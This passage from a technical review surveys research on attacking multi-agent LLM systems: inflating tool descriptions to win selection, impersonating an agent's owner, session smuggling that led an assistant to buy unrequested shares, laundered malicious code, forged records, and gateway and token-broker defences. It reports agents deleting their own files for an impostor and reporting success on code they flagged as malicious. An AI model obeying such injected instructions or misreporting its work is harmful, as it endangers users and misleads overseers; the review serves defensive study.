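where $S_{\mathrm{lex}}$ measures shared words and $S_{\mathrm{vec}}$ measures closeness in meaning. The optimised text mainly raises $S_{\mathrm{vec}}$. With an average number of downloads, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. A new skill with no downloads won in 94% of cases against other new skills at launch, but only 40% an hour later, after they had gathered some downloads. Popularity seems to provide some protection, at least until attackers start faking downloads.

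The ranking and selection results don't combine into one success rate. *MetaCascade* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the same malicious skill both gets onto the shortlist and is then selected by the agent. If the two stages were independent, rates of 80% and 77.6% would give about 62%. They may well not be, because a description that resembles the request helps at both stages. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that this resemblance was the strongest predictor of which tool a model selected. It also found that further training on text full of one tool's description made a model choose that tool more often, which gives an attacker a way to bypass the registry.

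Attackers can automate the rewriting too. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly revised a tool's name and description using feedback from a language model, which raised the tool's share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%.

### Which parts of a listing matter most

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, separated the effects of a tool's server name, tool name, description and parameters, meaning the fields that a caller must fill in. They changed one of these at a time for five tasks, such as sending an email or checking the weather. They then estimated each effect with a standard model of choice, in which the probability of selecting tool $i$ is

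$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the version being tested and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. For GPT-5.4 mini and the email task, $\beta$ was 1.37 for a fuller description and 4.13 for a more common parameter name. If the model chose between two tools, only one of which had the tested version, and position had no effect, it would choose the tool with the fuller description 80% of the time and the tool with the more common parameter name 98% of the time.

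Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect overall. Renaming an email tool's field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share of selections to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an internal number they didn't have. Fuller descriptions helped in 21 of 30 comparisons and never clearly hurt.

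This matters more for MCP than for A2A, because an Agent Card has no comparable list of parameters. An A2A orchestrator has to rely mainly on the card's free text, which is the easiest part to embellish.

### Trust in a familiar label

An orchestrator may also choose a sub-agent because of who made it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each orchestrator four sub-agents for jobs such as freeing disk space. One sub-agent had a risky goal, and the other three served the user. Labels showed each sub-agent's model, its tier, or whether it shared the orchestrator's model family. Some of these labels were false.

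Orchestrators obtained an answer from the risky sub-agent in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the sub-agent's answer determined the outcome rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The label probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Each labelling scheme seems to have come with its own set of sub-agents, which could explain some of the difference. In the paper's example for family labels, the truthful version uses sub-agents from four model families, while the reversed version uses four copies of one model.

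Mao and colleagues also tested labels that the system proves are genuine. With MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, the average harm score rose in all three agent frameworks, in one of them from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100. They suggest that proof makes a label more persuasive without making the sub-agent safer. If an attacker had taken over the travel firm's flight agent, the firm's verified name could mislead an orchestrator in the same way.

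### Whether newer models choose better

Li and colleagues ran their lookalike tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best but still failed some trials. No study has repeated the test on newer models, so the evidence about progress is indirect.

In the closest comparison, *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker is a legitimate participant that manipulates only what it normally publishes or returns. In one finance task, a coordinator needs the approval status of a batch of payments. The attacker rewrites its description so that the coordinator will consult its service, and a payment operator then decides whether to rely on the answer.

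In A2A trials with the newer models, attacks on identity achieved their immediate aim at the selection stage 98% to 100% of the time, and attacks on capability claims did so 97% to 100% of the time. Between 81% and 88% of these successful attacks went on to change the outcome of the task, and later agents stopped the rest.

These rates count only the manipulated runs, so they don't show how often the coordinator would have chosen the same service without manipulation. For some outcomes, the same model served as both agent and judge, which could hide mistakes common to both roles. The scenarios also made later steps depend on the attacker's contribution, so a real task with more independent sources might be harder to disrupt.

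Models are easier to compare within a single study. In Wang's exploratory trials, DeepSeek-V3 chose a sales-heavy listing 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was about as susceptible to praise as the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, but chose tools with inadequate limits less often. None of these experiments tested the strongest models now available.

Current models choose well when the request contains a requirement they can check against the listing. Li, Qiao and Gao asked five models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to send an email and copy a second person. They offered two tools, only one of which had a field for copied recipients. All five models chose the right tool, even when it came second in the list. But a false claim in the listing would pass the same kind of check.

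## Attack experiments after work has been delegated

An orchestrator that has picked a genuine and competent flight agent still has to deal with everything that agent sends back. The payment agent fails on identity if it mistakes an attacker for the user. It fails on authority if it correctly identifies the flight agent as the sender of a message but lets that agent raise the budget, which only the user may do. It fails on judgement if it pays an invoice that shows clear signs of forgery. Some attacks combine these failures, but it helps to separate them because a better model prevents some kinds more than others.

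### A false owner in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in a live laboratory system. Each agent ran on OpenClaw, on its own virtual machine, and had an email account, memory files, a connection to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Each agent's owner controlled its permissions.

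One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash detected the mismatch between the name and the ID and refused again.

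The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel with Ash. The channel had no record of the earlier refusals, and Ash accepted the impostor as Chris based only on the display name and tone. Ash then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character on the impostor's instructions. The impostor could also rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

Ash's suspicion existed only as text in the first conversation, so it disappeared when another began in a new channel. Cai and colleagues had found the opposite problem, with OpenClaw sub-agents inheriting too much from their parents. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would work on Discord, but it is harder for an agent that deals with people on several platforms, some of which may have no reliable ID.

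An impostor can also get an agent to send false messages from the agent's own account. After the two weeks were over, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email an invented accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. Checking the sender would only have confirmed that the email came from Ash.

Case studies like these show that a failure is possible under realistic conditions, but not how often it happens. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. The cases also can't be used to rank models, because different people attacked different agents in different ways.

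Some of the attacks failed. One researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. However, they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. This method would have failed if the warning had been true, because the thief would have controlled the account.

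Contact between agents was more useful in another case. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, and only Mira complied. When the two later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to explore their file systems, and Mira replied that it would stop complying.

### Instructions in a sub-agent's reply

Checking an agent's identity doesn't prevent that agent from sending malicious instructions. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in late 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegates the request to a research agent over A2A. A remote agent can ask questions before it finishes a task, and the malicious research agent carries out the attack during this exchange.

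In the first of two demonstrations, the research agent asked harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research agent sent additional "processing requirements" before returning the news summary, and the assistant bought ten shares that the user had never asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news summary.

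For the trade to happen, the attacker had to already control a research agent that the assistant had connected to, and had to know which tools the assistant had, either from public information or from the first attack. The assistant also had to be able to buy shares without the user's approval. Unit 42 reports no success rate, had not seen the attack in real use, and does not attribute it to a flaw in A2A itself. Palo Alto Networks sells products meant to stop such attacks.

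This was a failure of authority, because a request for news doesn't entitle the news provider to trade on the user's account. A signed Agent Card wouldn't have prevented the purchase, since the research agent was the one the assistant had meant to contact.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) showed that an attacker can succeed with just a web page or file, without controlling an agent. For example, a user asks the system to open a file that contains a fake error message stating that the file must be run as a program before it can be read. The agent that reads files reports this error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats it as a normal obstacle and tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

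Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a status report from a trusted sub-agent. The attack exploits these systems' useful ability to change plans when something goes wrong.

The experiments tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using two OpenAI models and two Google models, with ten runs of each variant. When a malicious web page started the attack, the average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and its type of orchestrator. These averages are approximate, since some don't match the results for individual models. For one version of AutoGen, the reported average is 58%, but the four models' rates average about 77%.

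The effect of laundering was clearest with GPT-4o. A system running on GPT-4o never executed such code when a user directly asked it to, but systems running on the same model executed it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request arrived through the web page. Standard prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time.

A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious in its comments but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

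An attacker can also plant a source of instructions and change it later. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules. Ash followed the rules and at one point tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

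### Does a model obey agents more readily than people?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues argue that models apply weaker safety standards to other agents than to people. They gave 18 models a command to install a malicious program. Seventeen ran the command when it came from a user, 15 when it came from hidden text in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent that had read the document.

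These figures are counts of vulnerable models, not attack success rates. Each model faced six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and counted as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. By the challenge formula, a model with a 15% chance of obeying in each of 18 independent trials would count as vulnerable about 95% of the time. The difference between 17 and 18 is one model, Llama 4, which refused the user but obeyed the agent. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, refused only the hidden text.

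Besides the sender, the experiment also changed the receiving agent's role and the context it saw. The agent's job was to carry out whatever the calling agent sent, and the command arrived without the surrounding text that might have looked suspicious. Either difference, rather than greater trust in machines, could explain why the agent complied.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports attacks on a test system of six agents. Instructions passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for instructions hidden in retrieved material. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents cast as lower in status complied with unsafe requests more often than agents cast as higher in status. The requests were for text, such as a dirty joke, so it's unclear how far this finding applies to actions such as payments.

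*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) isolates the effect of messages between agents. It freezes everything that happened earlier in a run and changes only whether an agent receives the other agents' real messages or a placebo. Across four models, the real messages increased rule violations on optional tasks by 16.4 percentage points. An exploratory analysis suggests that most of the risk comes from messages recommending that the agent act directly. But in control tasks with a required route, real messages raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points. Blocking messages between agents would therefore also remove information they need to work safely.

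### How a forged record gets past a strong orchestrator

Attacks don't have to contain instructions. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted false information for two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their only change to either product was to make the orchestrator delegate. In Claude Code they did this by removing the orchestrator's file tools, but in Codex they could only instruct it to delegate.

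The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, by searching a folder of records. The folder held the genuine record and at least one forgery. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheaper ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the attack changed from right to wrong.

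| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads the files | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | Not tested | 128 | Not tested |
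| Codex, correction notice | 172 | Not tested | 180 | Not tested |

In the first three rows, the strong model almost never failed when it read the files itself or delegated the reading to an equally strong model, but it often failed when it delegated to a cheaper one. Delegating the search of a folder without forgeries also caused no errors, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failures.

The paper's title overstates the result a little. With five forged documents, the system made 75 errors, fewer than the 136 the cheaper model made alone. The abstract's claim that strong orchestrators made almost no errors also leaves out the correction notice, which fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 cases without delegation. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that delegation adds a weakness mainly when the cheaper model misses a forgery that the strong one would have caught.

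Part of the explanation is that the cheaper model often leaves a warning out of its report. With five forged documents, Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line every time it read the files, but Haiku reported it in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator's final answer was wrong 64% of the time when the report left out the warning and 22% of the time when the report included it. The archivist's note produced no clear pattern of this kind, and the experiment didn't control what the reports contained, so these omissions may not be the main cause.

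The orchestrator also checked less when it delegated. With five forged documents, it averaged 3.2 rounds of tool use, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates can still verify claims but no longer has an occasion to, though they haven't tested this directly. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

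In a separate test, models adopted a false report more often when it came as a sub-agent's tool result (85% of the time) than when the identical text came as a message from another agent (46%, based on only 39 trials). Labeling a sub-agent's answer as a tool result may therefore make a false answer more convincing.

In a chain simulated by Wang and Mannby, an attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines others' results. Five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. They had no other source to compare it with, so this is weak evidence of poor judgement. When they were also given the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials.

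More sources help less when the orchestrator gives too much weight to the wrong one. Mao and colleagues examined runs in which another sub-agent had contradicted the risky one. The orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72% of these runs, averaged across 16 combinations of model and framework. Only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs included such a contradiction. In most tasks where the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, it never received contradicting evidence.

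Consulting all four sub-agents cut the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but it cut the share in which the risk spread further by only five percentage points. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before any agent had acted, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. For the flight booking, a second opinion is most useful before the payment agent pays.

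### What a stronger model changes

A stronger model can't recover information it never receives. In the private channel, a more careful model might have checked the user ID without being told to. But if a platform shows only a display name, no model can reliably tell Chris from someone using his name. In the simulated chain, even the strongest aggregators needed the original record.

Stronger models seem better at refusing instructions from a source with no right to give them, but strength isn't the only factor. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measures prompt injection against single agents, in tasks that include legal filings and confidential emails. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, 59.1% against GPT-5.4 and 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. They succeeded 30.9% of the time against OSS-120B, a smaller open model than the GPT models, partly because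 it failed to take in some of the injected text. Wang and Mannby found that explicit instructions to automated readers failed wherever they tried them.

More capable models can also be better at carrying out an attack. Triedman and colleagues found that on CrewAI, attacks to steal personal data, which take several steps, usually worked more often with GPT-4o as orchestrator than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They attribute this to GPT-4o being more reliable on long tasks.

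Judgement doesn't improve evenly either. Wang and Mannby measured how often 18 models changed a correct answer after seeing a forged document, and how often after another agent simply asserted the wrong answer. Models that resisted one tended to give in to the other (correlation −0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to a bare assertion but accepted the forged document every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave in to 51% of the assertions but only 8% of the documents. The weaker model's resistance to documents may not reflect careful reading, but the stronger models' habit of trusting evidence over opinion makes them vulnerable to forgery.

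Mao and colleagues found that, within each model family, the stronger orchestrator was quicker to reassign work after contradicting evidence arrived. But the systems that caused the least harm didn't always handle such evidence best. With the OpenCode framework, Kimi K3 had the lowest harm score of the eight orchestrators, yet it acted on the risky answer in 92% of the cases with contradicting evidence, compared with 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

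Some forgeries contain no signs that a model could detect with better judgement. When Wang and Mannby removed both warning signs from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in all 180. Accepting it was reasonable given the files, because later, properly referenced corrections in an archive normally replace earlier records. To catch such a forgery, the system would need information about who was allowed to write to the folder.

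## Tests of enforcing limits outside the model

Even strong models accepted some of the forged records and injected instructions in these experiments. Other designs therefore limit what an agent can do even if an attacker already controls its model.

*Delegation Without Trust*, from August 2026, sets the standard most explicitly. Even if an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it or use a token stolen from another agent, and its actions must leave a record that leads back through the delegation chain.

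So a hijacked payment agent that buys a ticket for the wrong day still meets the standard if it pays the airline no more than 600 euros.

An instruction in a prompt can't enforce the standard, so a gateway outside the model has to allow or refuse each call, as in the four systems below. All four assume that the attacker can't take over the gateway, forge its signatures or bypass it.

### Four threats and the defaults of four frameworks

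*Delegation Without Trust* considers four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task requires.

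The paper derives eight requirements from these threats and compares them with what three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP provide by default. The three frameworks meet none of the eight. MCP meets some of them, at least in part:

| Requirement | Does MCP meet it by default? |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each handover | No |
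| A token works only for the agent it belongs to | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly |
| Cancelling a grant takes effect promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

The researchers rate LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen as vulnerable to all four threats. They rate MCP as vulnerable to three and partially protected against the fourth, token theft, because each MCP token works at only one server. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, but based the other ratings on reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the July 2026 specification of MCP.

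None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. The result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain and LangGraph. The MCP ratings depend more on judgement, and a second table in the same paper gives MCP different ratings for changing keys, cancelling grants and keeping logs.

### A broker between agents and tools

The paper then builds a broker, a gateway that issues tokens as well as checking them. In the flight example, it would work like this:

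1. Each agent proves its identity with a workload identity, a cryptographic credential that belongs to a running program instead of a person.
2. The user logs in, and the broker turns her grant into a first token, which permits fare searches and payments of up to 600 euros.
3. The orchestrator asks the broker for a narrower token for the payment agent. The broker adds a condition that the payee must be the airline, ties the token to the payment agent's identity and gives it a short life.
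4. The payment agent sends every call through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, conditions and holder, and whether anyone has revoked it. It then records the delegation chain in a log.
5. If the user cancels, the broker revokes her token and every token derived from it.

The holder of a macaroon can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. In this design, the broker takes part in every handover, which makes revocation easier but means delegation stops if the broker is down.

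The broker blocked all four threats. It also withstood eleven attacks on its own design, such as removing a condition or delegating a token that belonged to another agent. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, some generated at random and others altered from genuine ones. Nobody could guess a valid signature even in trillions of attempts, so this last test mainly checks for programming errors.

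The researchers also measured how far the damage from a compromised sub-agent could spread. They generated 2,000 delegation scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all agents shared one bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions its part of the task included, 1.5 on average.

Both numbers follow from the set-up, since 8,100 is the size of the environment and 1.5 is the average size of a sub-task. The more useful finding is that the 1.5 figure doesn't grow with the environment, though this assumes that every sub-agent received exactly the grant it needed.

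In the one attack that succeeded, an attacker who stole both an agent's workload identity and its token could use the token freely, because the broker had no other way to tell the attacker from the agent. The paper presents this as an assumption rather than a flaw. The tokens are therefore only as safe as the system that issues and protects the identities.

The claim to have blocked the confused deputy threat also needs qualifying. The paper defines this threat as an authorised agent doing something that nobody intended. The broker checks only whether the token permits an action, so the misuse it blocked must have been one the token didn't permit. An unintended action within the token's permissions, as with the ticket for the wrong day, would pass every check.

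Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield that uses the same principles. They tested a small broker separate from that product. They haven't released the broker's code, connected the broker to any of the frameworks or run it with a live model. The tests therefore show that the broker's logic is sound, but not how much useful work an agent could still do under it.

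### Forbidding combinations of permitted actions

A token can't stop an agent from sending the user's calendar to the travel firm if it may both read the calendar and email the firm. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, deals with this by having the gateway remember what the agents have already done in a session. The gateway admits an action only if it passes six checks:

1. **Identity:** the agent is a verified member of the delegation chain.
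2. **Scope:** the action is within the agent's narrowed permissions, doesn't complete a forbidden combination and stays within limits such as a maximum number of irreversible actions.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, which prevents replays from other sessions.
4. **Approval:** an action with a high impact score has a single-use approval for exactly that action and its details.
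5. **Evidence:** the gateway can record the action, and refuses it otherwise.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Someone defines the forbidden combinations by sorting every tool into a type, such as "read" or "send outside", and listing pairs of types that may not both occur in one session. If "read" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, an agent that has read the calendar can't email the travel firm. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy to a colleague, even if every pair in the sequence is allowed.

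The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for risky uses. Under that rule, no agent may have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. (The forum is an industry body for AI developers.)

Muruaga proves that forbidden pairs prevent any sequence of admitted actions from producing a harmful outcome, under two main conditions. Every harmful outcome must require at least one pair on the list, and the gateway must decide on actions one at a time.

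The first condition is hard to meet, because someone has to think of every harmful outcome in advance. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in one test rose from 0% to 39.9%. A user's declared task can also lift the ban on a pair, since some tasks consist of reading something and sending it to someone, and those are the tasks where a leak would be easiest to hide.

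### What the 3,154 test instances contain

Muruaga's evaluation uses three public benchmarks. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench contain attacks on agents that use tools. In AgentDojo, an agent encounters injected instructions while working on a user's task in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software.

| Test | Instances | Result with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 handovers | 99 | All decisions as expected |
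| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Data theft succeeded in 0% of 544 cases, direct harm in 60.4% of 510 |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Disruptive attacks succeeded in 0% of 200 cases, stealthy ones in 30% of 200 |
| AgentDojo with a hijacked model | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, user tasks completed | 949 | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer |
| Muruaga's own scenarios | 43 | 23 of 24 attacks blocked, 19 permitted actions admitted |

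The total of 3,154 overstates the amount of security evidence. The 949 instances measure how many user tasks the agent completed, and they overlap with the 609 because both come from the same set of AgentDojo tasks. The InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench tests involve no live model and only check whether the gateway would allow the attacker's tool call.

The test with a hijacked model comes closest to the standard in *Delegation Without Trust*. Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's tool call itself after the agent's first legitimate step, so the test didn't depend on the model falling for an injection. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the type, and never with it. The gateway reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false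 calendar entries.

In 14 of the 18 successful attacks, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's own task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two. The list of forbidden pairs didn't cover the other four attacks, which deleted files.

The 60.4% for direct harm has a related cause. These attacks need only one permitted action with harmful details, and the gateway doesn't check details. It could limit the payment agent to one payment, which would prevent two payments of 580 euros, but it wouldn't block a single payment of 740 euros. A token with a spending limit would, so the two methods complement each other.

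The gateway starts each session with an empty record, so one of Muruaga's own attacks got past it by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

The checks are fast. On an idle laptop, 99% took 0.24 milliseconds or less, not counting time spent on the network or the model. When the same laptop was busy, that figure rose to between 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds, and to 0.66 in the slowest repetition.

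The loss of useful work is more serious. Muruaga measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of a user task and an injected attack. Without the gateway, the agent completed about 84% of tasks. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points (roughly one in six of its successes) when the gateway blocked every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points (roughly one in ten) when a simulated person approved those actions. With no approvals, the loss ranged from 4.0 points in travel to 18.8 in banking.

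### Checking where a payee's name came from

*AGENTCAP* examines some details that Muruaga's gateway doesn't check. Before each call, the agent must choose a purpose from an approved list. If the policy permits the call, the system issues a signed token for that action. In the sample banking policy, the token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

The policy also marks sources as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as free text in a retrieved document. The system refuses a call if a sensitive detail, such as the payee, has appeared only in untrusted sources. An attacker's account number hidden in the flight offer would therefore fail this check, but the same number would pass if the user had typed it.

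This catches a type of attack that scope limits alone would miss, but it could also block the real booking. The airline's account number probably appears only in the flight agent's offer, because few users know it. Someone would have to mark that field as trusted, and the protection would then depend on the travel firm.

The system also keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8. Every refused or abnormal action cuts the score by 30%. With the default settings, an agent loses the right to change anything after two such actions and all its rights after three.

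The main tests ran two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with and without the system:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate without *AGENTCAP* | Attack success rate with *AGENTCAP* | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
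| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

GPT-5.4's score of zero seems to depend partly on the model. If enforcement alone had determined the results, attacks would have succeeded about equally often on both models. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only at a text reply, used details that the policy didn't protect, or came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The last two are gaps in the policy, which was the same for GPT-5.4. An attacker in full control of GPT-5.4 might therefore do better.

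The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own list of user tasks, then froze them before the test. This gave the policies an advantage over those in a real deployment, where a company rarely has a complete list of what its users will ask for. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so it's unclear how much the numbers would vary between runs.

Neither benchmark tests handovers between agents, but a few small scenarios do. In those, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

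### What DelegateGuard's Proposition 1 guarantees

According to Proposition 1, described earlier, a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data, as DelegateGuard does, can't stop an agent from sending secrets to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

The proposition shows one place where this kind of authorisation is insufficient. Tran-Truong and colleagues write that it shows exactly where such authorisation is sufficient, but it doesn't prove that anything is safe, including destinations hidden from outsiders. It also doesn't prove that adding a content check would close the gap, or that a leak will happen, since an agent has to attempt one.

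A separate, positive guarantee is that the monitor lets data move only when an unbroken chain of active grants leads back to the user, each grant is narrower than the one before, and the last one covers the action. This holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the data is labeled correctly.

The experiments fit the proposition well. In one test, agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B carried out five office workflows under attack and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 (20%) with it. Those nine were all of the code review runs, in which the agent posts comments that outsiders can read. With the monitor, no data leaked in the other four workflows.

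In a comparable test with scripted agents, a filter that looked for the secret itself stopped every leak, but it let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish because most of them involved sending confidential material to someone entitled to see it.

In a test of 26 attacks, DelegateGuard and a simple list of permitted destinations each had three leaks. In ten further cases, an agent either sent the wrong data to a permitted destination or acted after the user had cancelled. DelegateGuard refused all ten, and the list allowed them all.

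### The costs of policies, refusals and company boundaries

| System | Who sets the limits | Legitimate work lost in tests | What delegation between organisations would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegation Without Trust* | Whoever grants and narrows each token | Not measured | A broker that all of them trust |
| *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga) | A security team, which sorts the tools and lists forbidden combinations | 8.6 to 13.9 points, under attack | A gateway that sees the whole session |
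| *AGENTCAP* | A policy author, who sets purposes, trusted sources and protected details | 2.0 to 7.2 points, without attacks | Left to future work |
| DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong and colleagues) | Trusted software, which turns the user's task into a first grant | None with a correct grant | A monitor that every action passes through |

The losses aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. DelegateGuard was also tested on five workflows that each have a single legitimate destination, so their grants are easier to write than grants for the varied tasks in AgentDojo.

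Writing the policy takes substantial work. Muruaga needed three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer sequences for each part of AgentDojo. That is manageable, but someone also had to sort 11 to 32 tools into types and set up the check on intent.

Having a model write the policy would save work but may block more legitimate tasks. Two of the papers compared their systems with Progent, which checks tool calls against a written policy. With handwritten policies, Progent let the agent complete slightly more tasks than Muruaga's gateway did, and both stopped every attack counted in the comparison. In the *AGENTCAP* test, GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each task. Under attack, agents completed 59.6% of tasks with Progent and 74.9% with *AGENTCAP*, because the generated policies often rejected details that the model hadn't anticipated. *AGENTCAP*'s own policies were handwritten,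 so the gap partly reflects who wrote the policies rather than which system is better.

A mistake in a policy can let attacks through or block legitimate work. The unnecessary destination described earlier let most attacks through DelegateGuard. Three other mistakes (a wrong label, a missing permission to send and a purpose that was too broad) let no attacks through but blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Mistakes that block work are arguably less dangerous, since users will complain at once, whereas nobody may notice an overly generous grant until an attacker uses it. Automatic checks can help with both kinds of mistake. *AGENTCAP*'s policy analyser found a permission to delete customers that no agent could have used, because two rules contradicted each other.

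Asking a person to approve doubtful actions recovers some of the lost work. But the simulated person in Muruaga's test immediately approved every action that lacked only an approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns that real users may click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

All four designs are hardest to apply across company boundaries. Five organisations take part in the flight booking, and none of the designs shows how those organisations could share a gateway. The bank's gateway has no record that another firm's agent has read the user's calendar, so it can't block a forbidden pair. Anyone with the key to check the broker's tokens can also create new ones, which is also a limitation of macaroons.

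### What A2A 1.0 settles about authorising a task

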